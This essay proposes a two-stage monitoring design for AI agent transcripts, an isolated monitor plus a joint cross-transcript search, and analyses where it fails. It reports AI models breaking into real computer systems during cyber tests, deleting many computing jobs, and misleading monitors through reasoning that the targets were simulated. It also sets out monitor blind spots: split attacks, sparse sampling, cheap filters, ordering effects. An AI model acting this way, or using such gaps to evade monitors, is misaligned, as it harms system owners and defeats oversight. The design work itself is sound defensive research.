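The evidence on contamination favours judging each transcript separately, but some misconduct is visible only when an overseer compares transcripts. A system could do both in turn. The design below is inferred from that evidence and has not been tested.

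1. A monitor reads each transcript in its own prompt. It gives a score and lists the relevant facts, with quotations.
2. Another model searches groups of transcripts that have something in common, such as a user, a target or a project. It answers a question about the group, such as whether the transcripts belong to one attack, and cites the transcripts that support its answer.
3. The system keeps both records. The joint search can add a finding, but it can't overwrite an isolated score.

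Suppose an agent saves an oddly named program during one job, and another agent runs it a week later during a different job. The monitor reads each transcript alone and gives it a suspicion score of 2 out of 10. The joint search finds the shared file and reports a possible link, citing both transcripts. A reviewer who sees this report alongside the two low scores can tell that the suspicion rests entirely on the connection between the transcripts.

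The reviewer can also test the finding by running a fresh model call on only the two cited transcripts, once in each order. If the finding disappears, either the search did not cite all of its evidence or the other transcripts contaminated its verdict.

Isolation also helps the monitor catch attacks it might miss in a long, mostly harmless transcript. In a small test with 20 hard cases, Anthropic's offline monitor caught 87% of attacks. When 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript came before and after each case, it caught 32%. Anthropic notes that the second figure is less representative of its own system, which runs the monitor many times during a transcript.

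Parts of the design already exist. For some kinds of label, Pilditch and colleagues' software stores each judge's original answer and any later change by a reviewing model. They caution that agreement between judges doesn't prove a label is correct. Anthropic's pipeline also has a monitor followed by a broader review, but its later stage removes flags.

Some filtering is unavoidable. At the rates Anthropic reports, 100,000 exchanges would produce about 1,000 flags, of which 50 would survive the filter. Keeping the original flags at least lets someone sample the other 950 for mistakes. Anthropic reports two such mistakes, in which the monitor flagged Mythos Preview for accidentally deleting large numbers of computing jobs, but the filter didn't pass the flags on. Anthropic thinks the filter focused too heavily on high-risk behaviour.

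### Where this design could fail

A joint search can only connect transcripts that the system has collected. According to one account of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened in a part of its traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. Sampling harms a joint search far more than isolated verdicts, because a joint search only works with at least two related transcripts. If an attack consists of 30 transcripts and the system samples each independently at 0.2%, it has a 6% chance of collecting at least one and a 0.17% chance of collecting two or more. At a 25% sampling rate, the chance of collecting two or more is 99.8%. A company that can't monitor everything should therefore sample whole users or projects rather than scattered transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports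 that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

The joint search would also fail if it read only the transcripts that the isolated monitor had flagged, since the parts of a divided attack may all look innocent. But reading everything is expensive, so real searches start with a cheap filter, and whatever the filter misses is never reviewed. Anthropic had this problem when it searched for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, about 2%. It found no further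 cases of similar severity, though it would have missed any in transcripts where the scan failed to recognise internet access.

Both stages can make the same mistake. The new offline monitors that Anthropic tested on these incidents missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to conclude that the systems it attacked were simulated. If the isolated monitor lists "simulated system" as a fact, a joint search that relies on the list will probably repeat the error. Using a model from another company for the search should help, as should giving it the agent's actions without the agent's reasoning.

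The joint search can itself be contaminated, because its findings may depend on the order of the transcripts and on how the system grouped them. Important searches therefore need repeating with different orders and groups. A limit on human review has a similar effect, even when each transcript is scored separately. If people can read only the 50 most suspicious transcripts each week, one that ranks 40th in a quiet week may rank 70th in a busy one and go unread. Having someone read every transcript that scores above a fixed threshold would prevent this for the most serious cases.

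People can also discard correct findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Those warnings concerned training tasks, not agents' conduct, but a reviewer could easily make the same mistake when shown two transcripts with low scores and an unusual claim that they are linked.

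For these reasons, the share of attacks that the isolated monitor flags doesn't measure how well the whole system works. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and later stages pass on 80% of those, only 72% reach a person. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks stay flagged through the full pipeline. Anthropic's April report does include one small test of the later stage. Staff added five attack transcripts to a day's traffic, and the stage passed on four. A sample of five is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.
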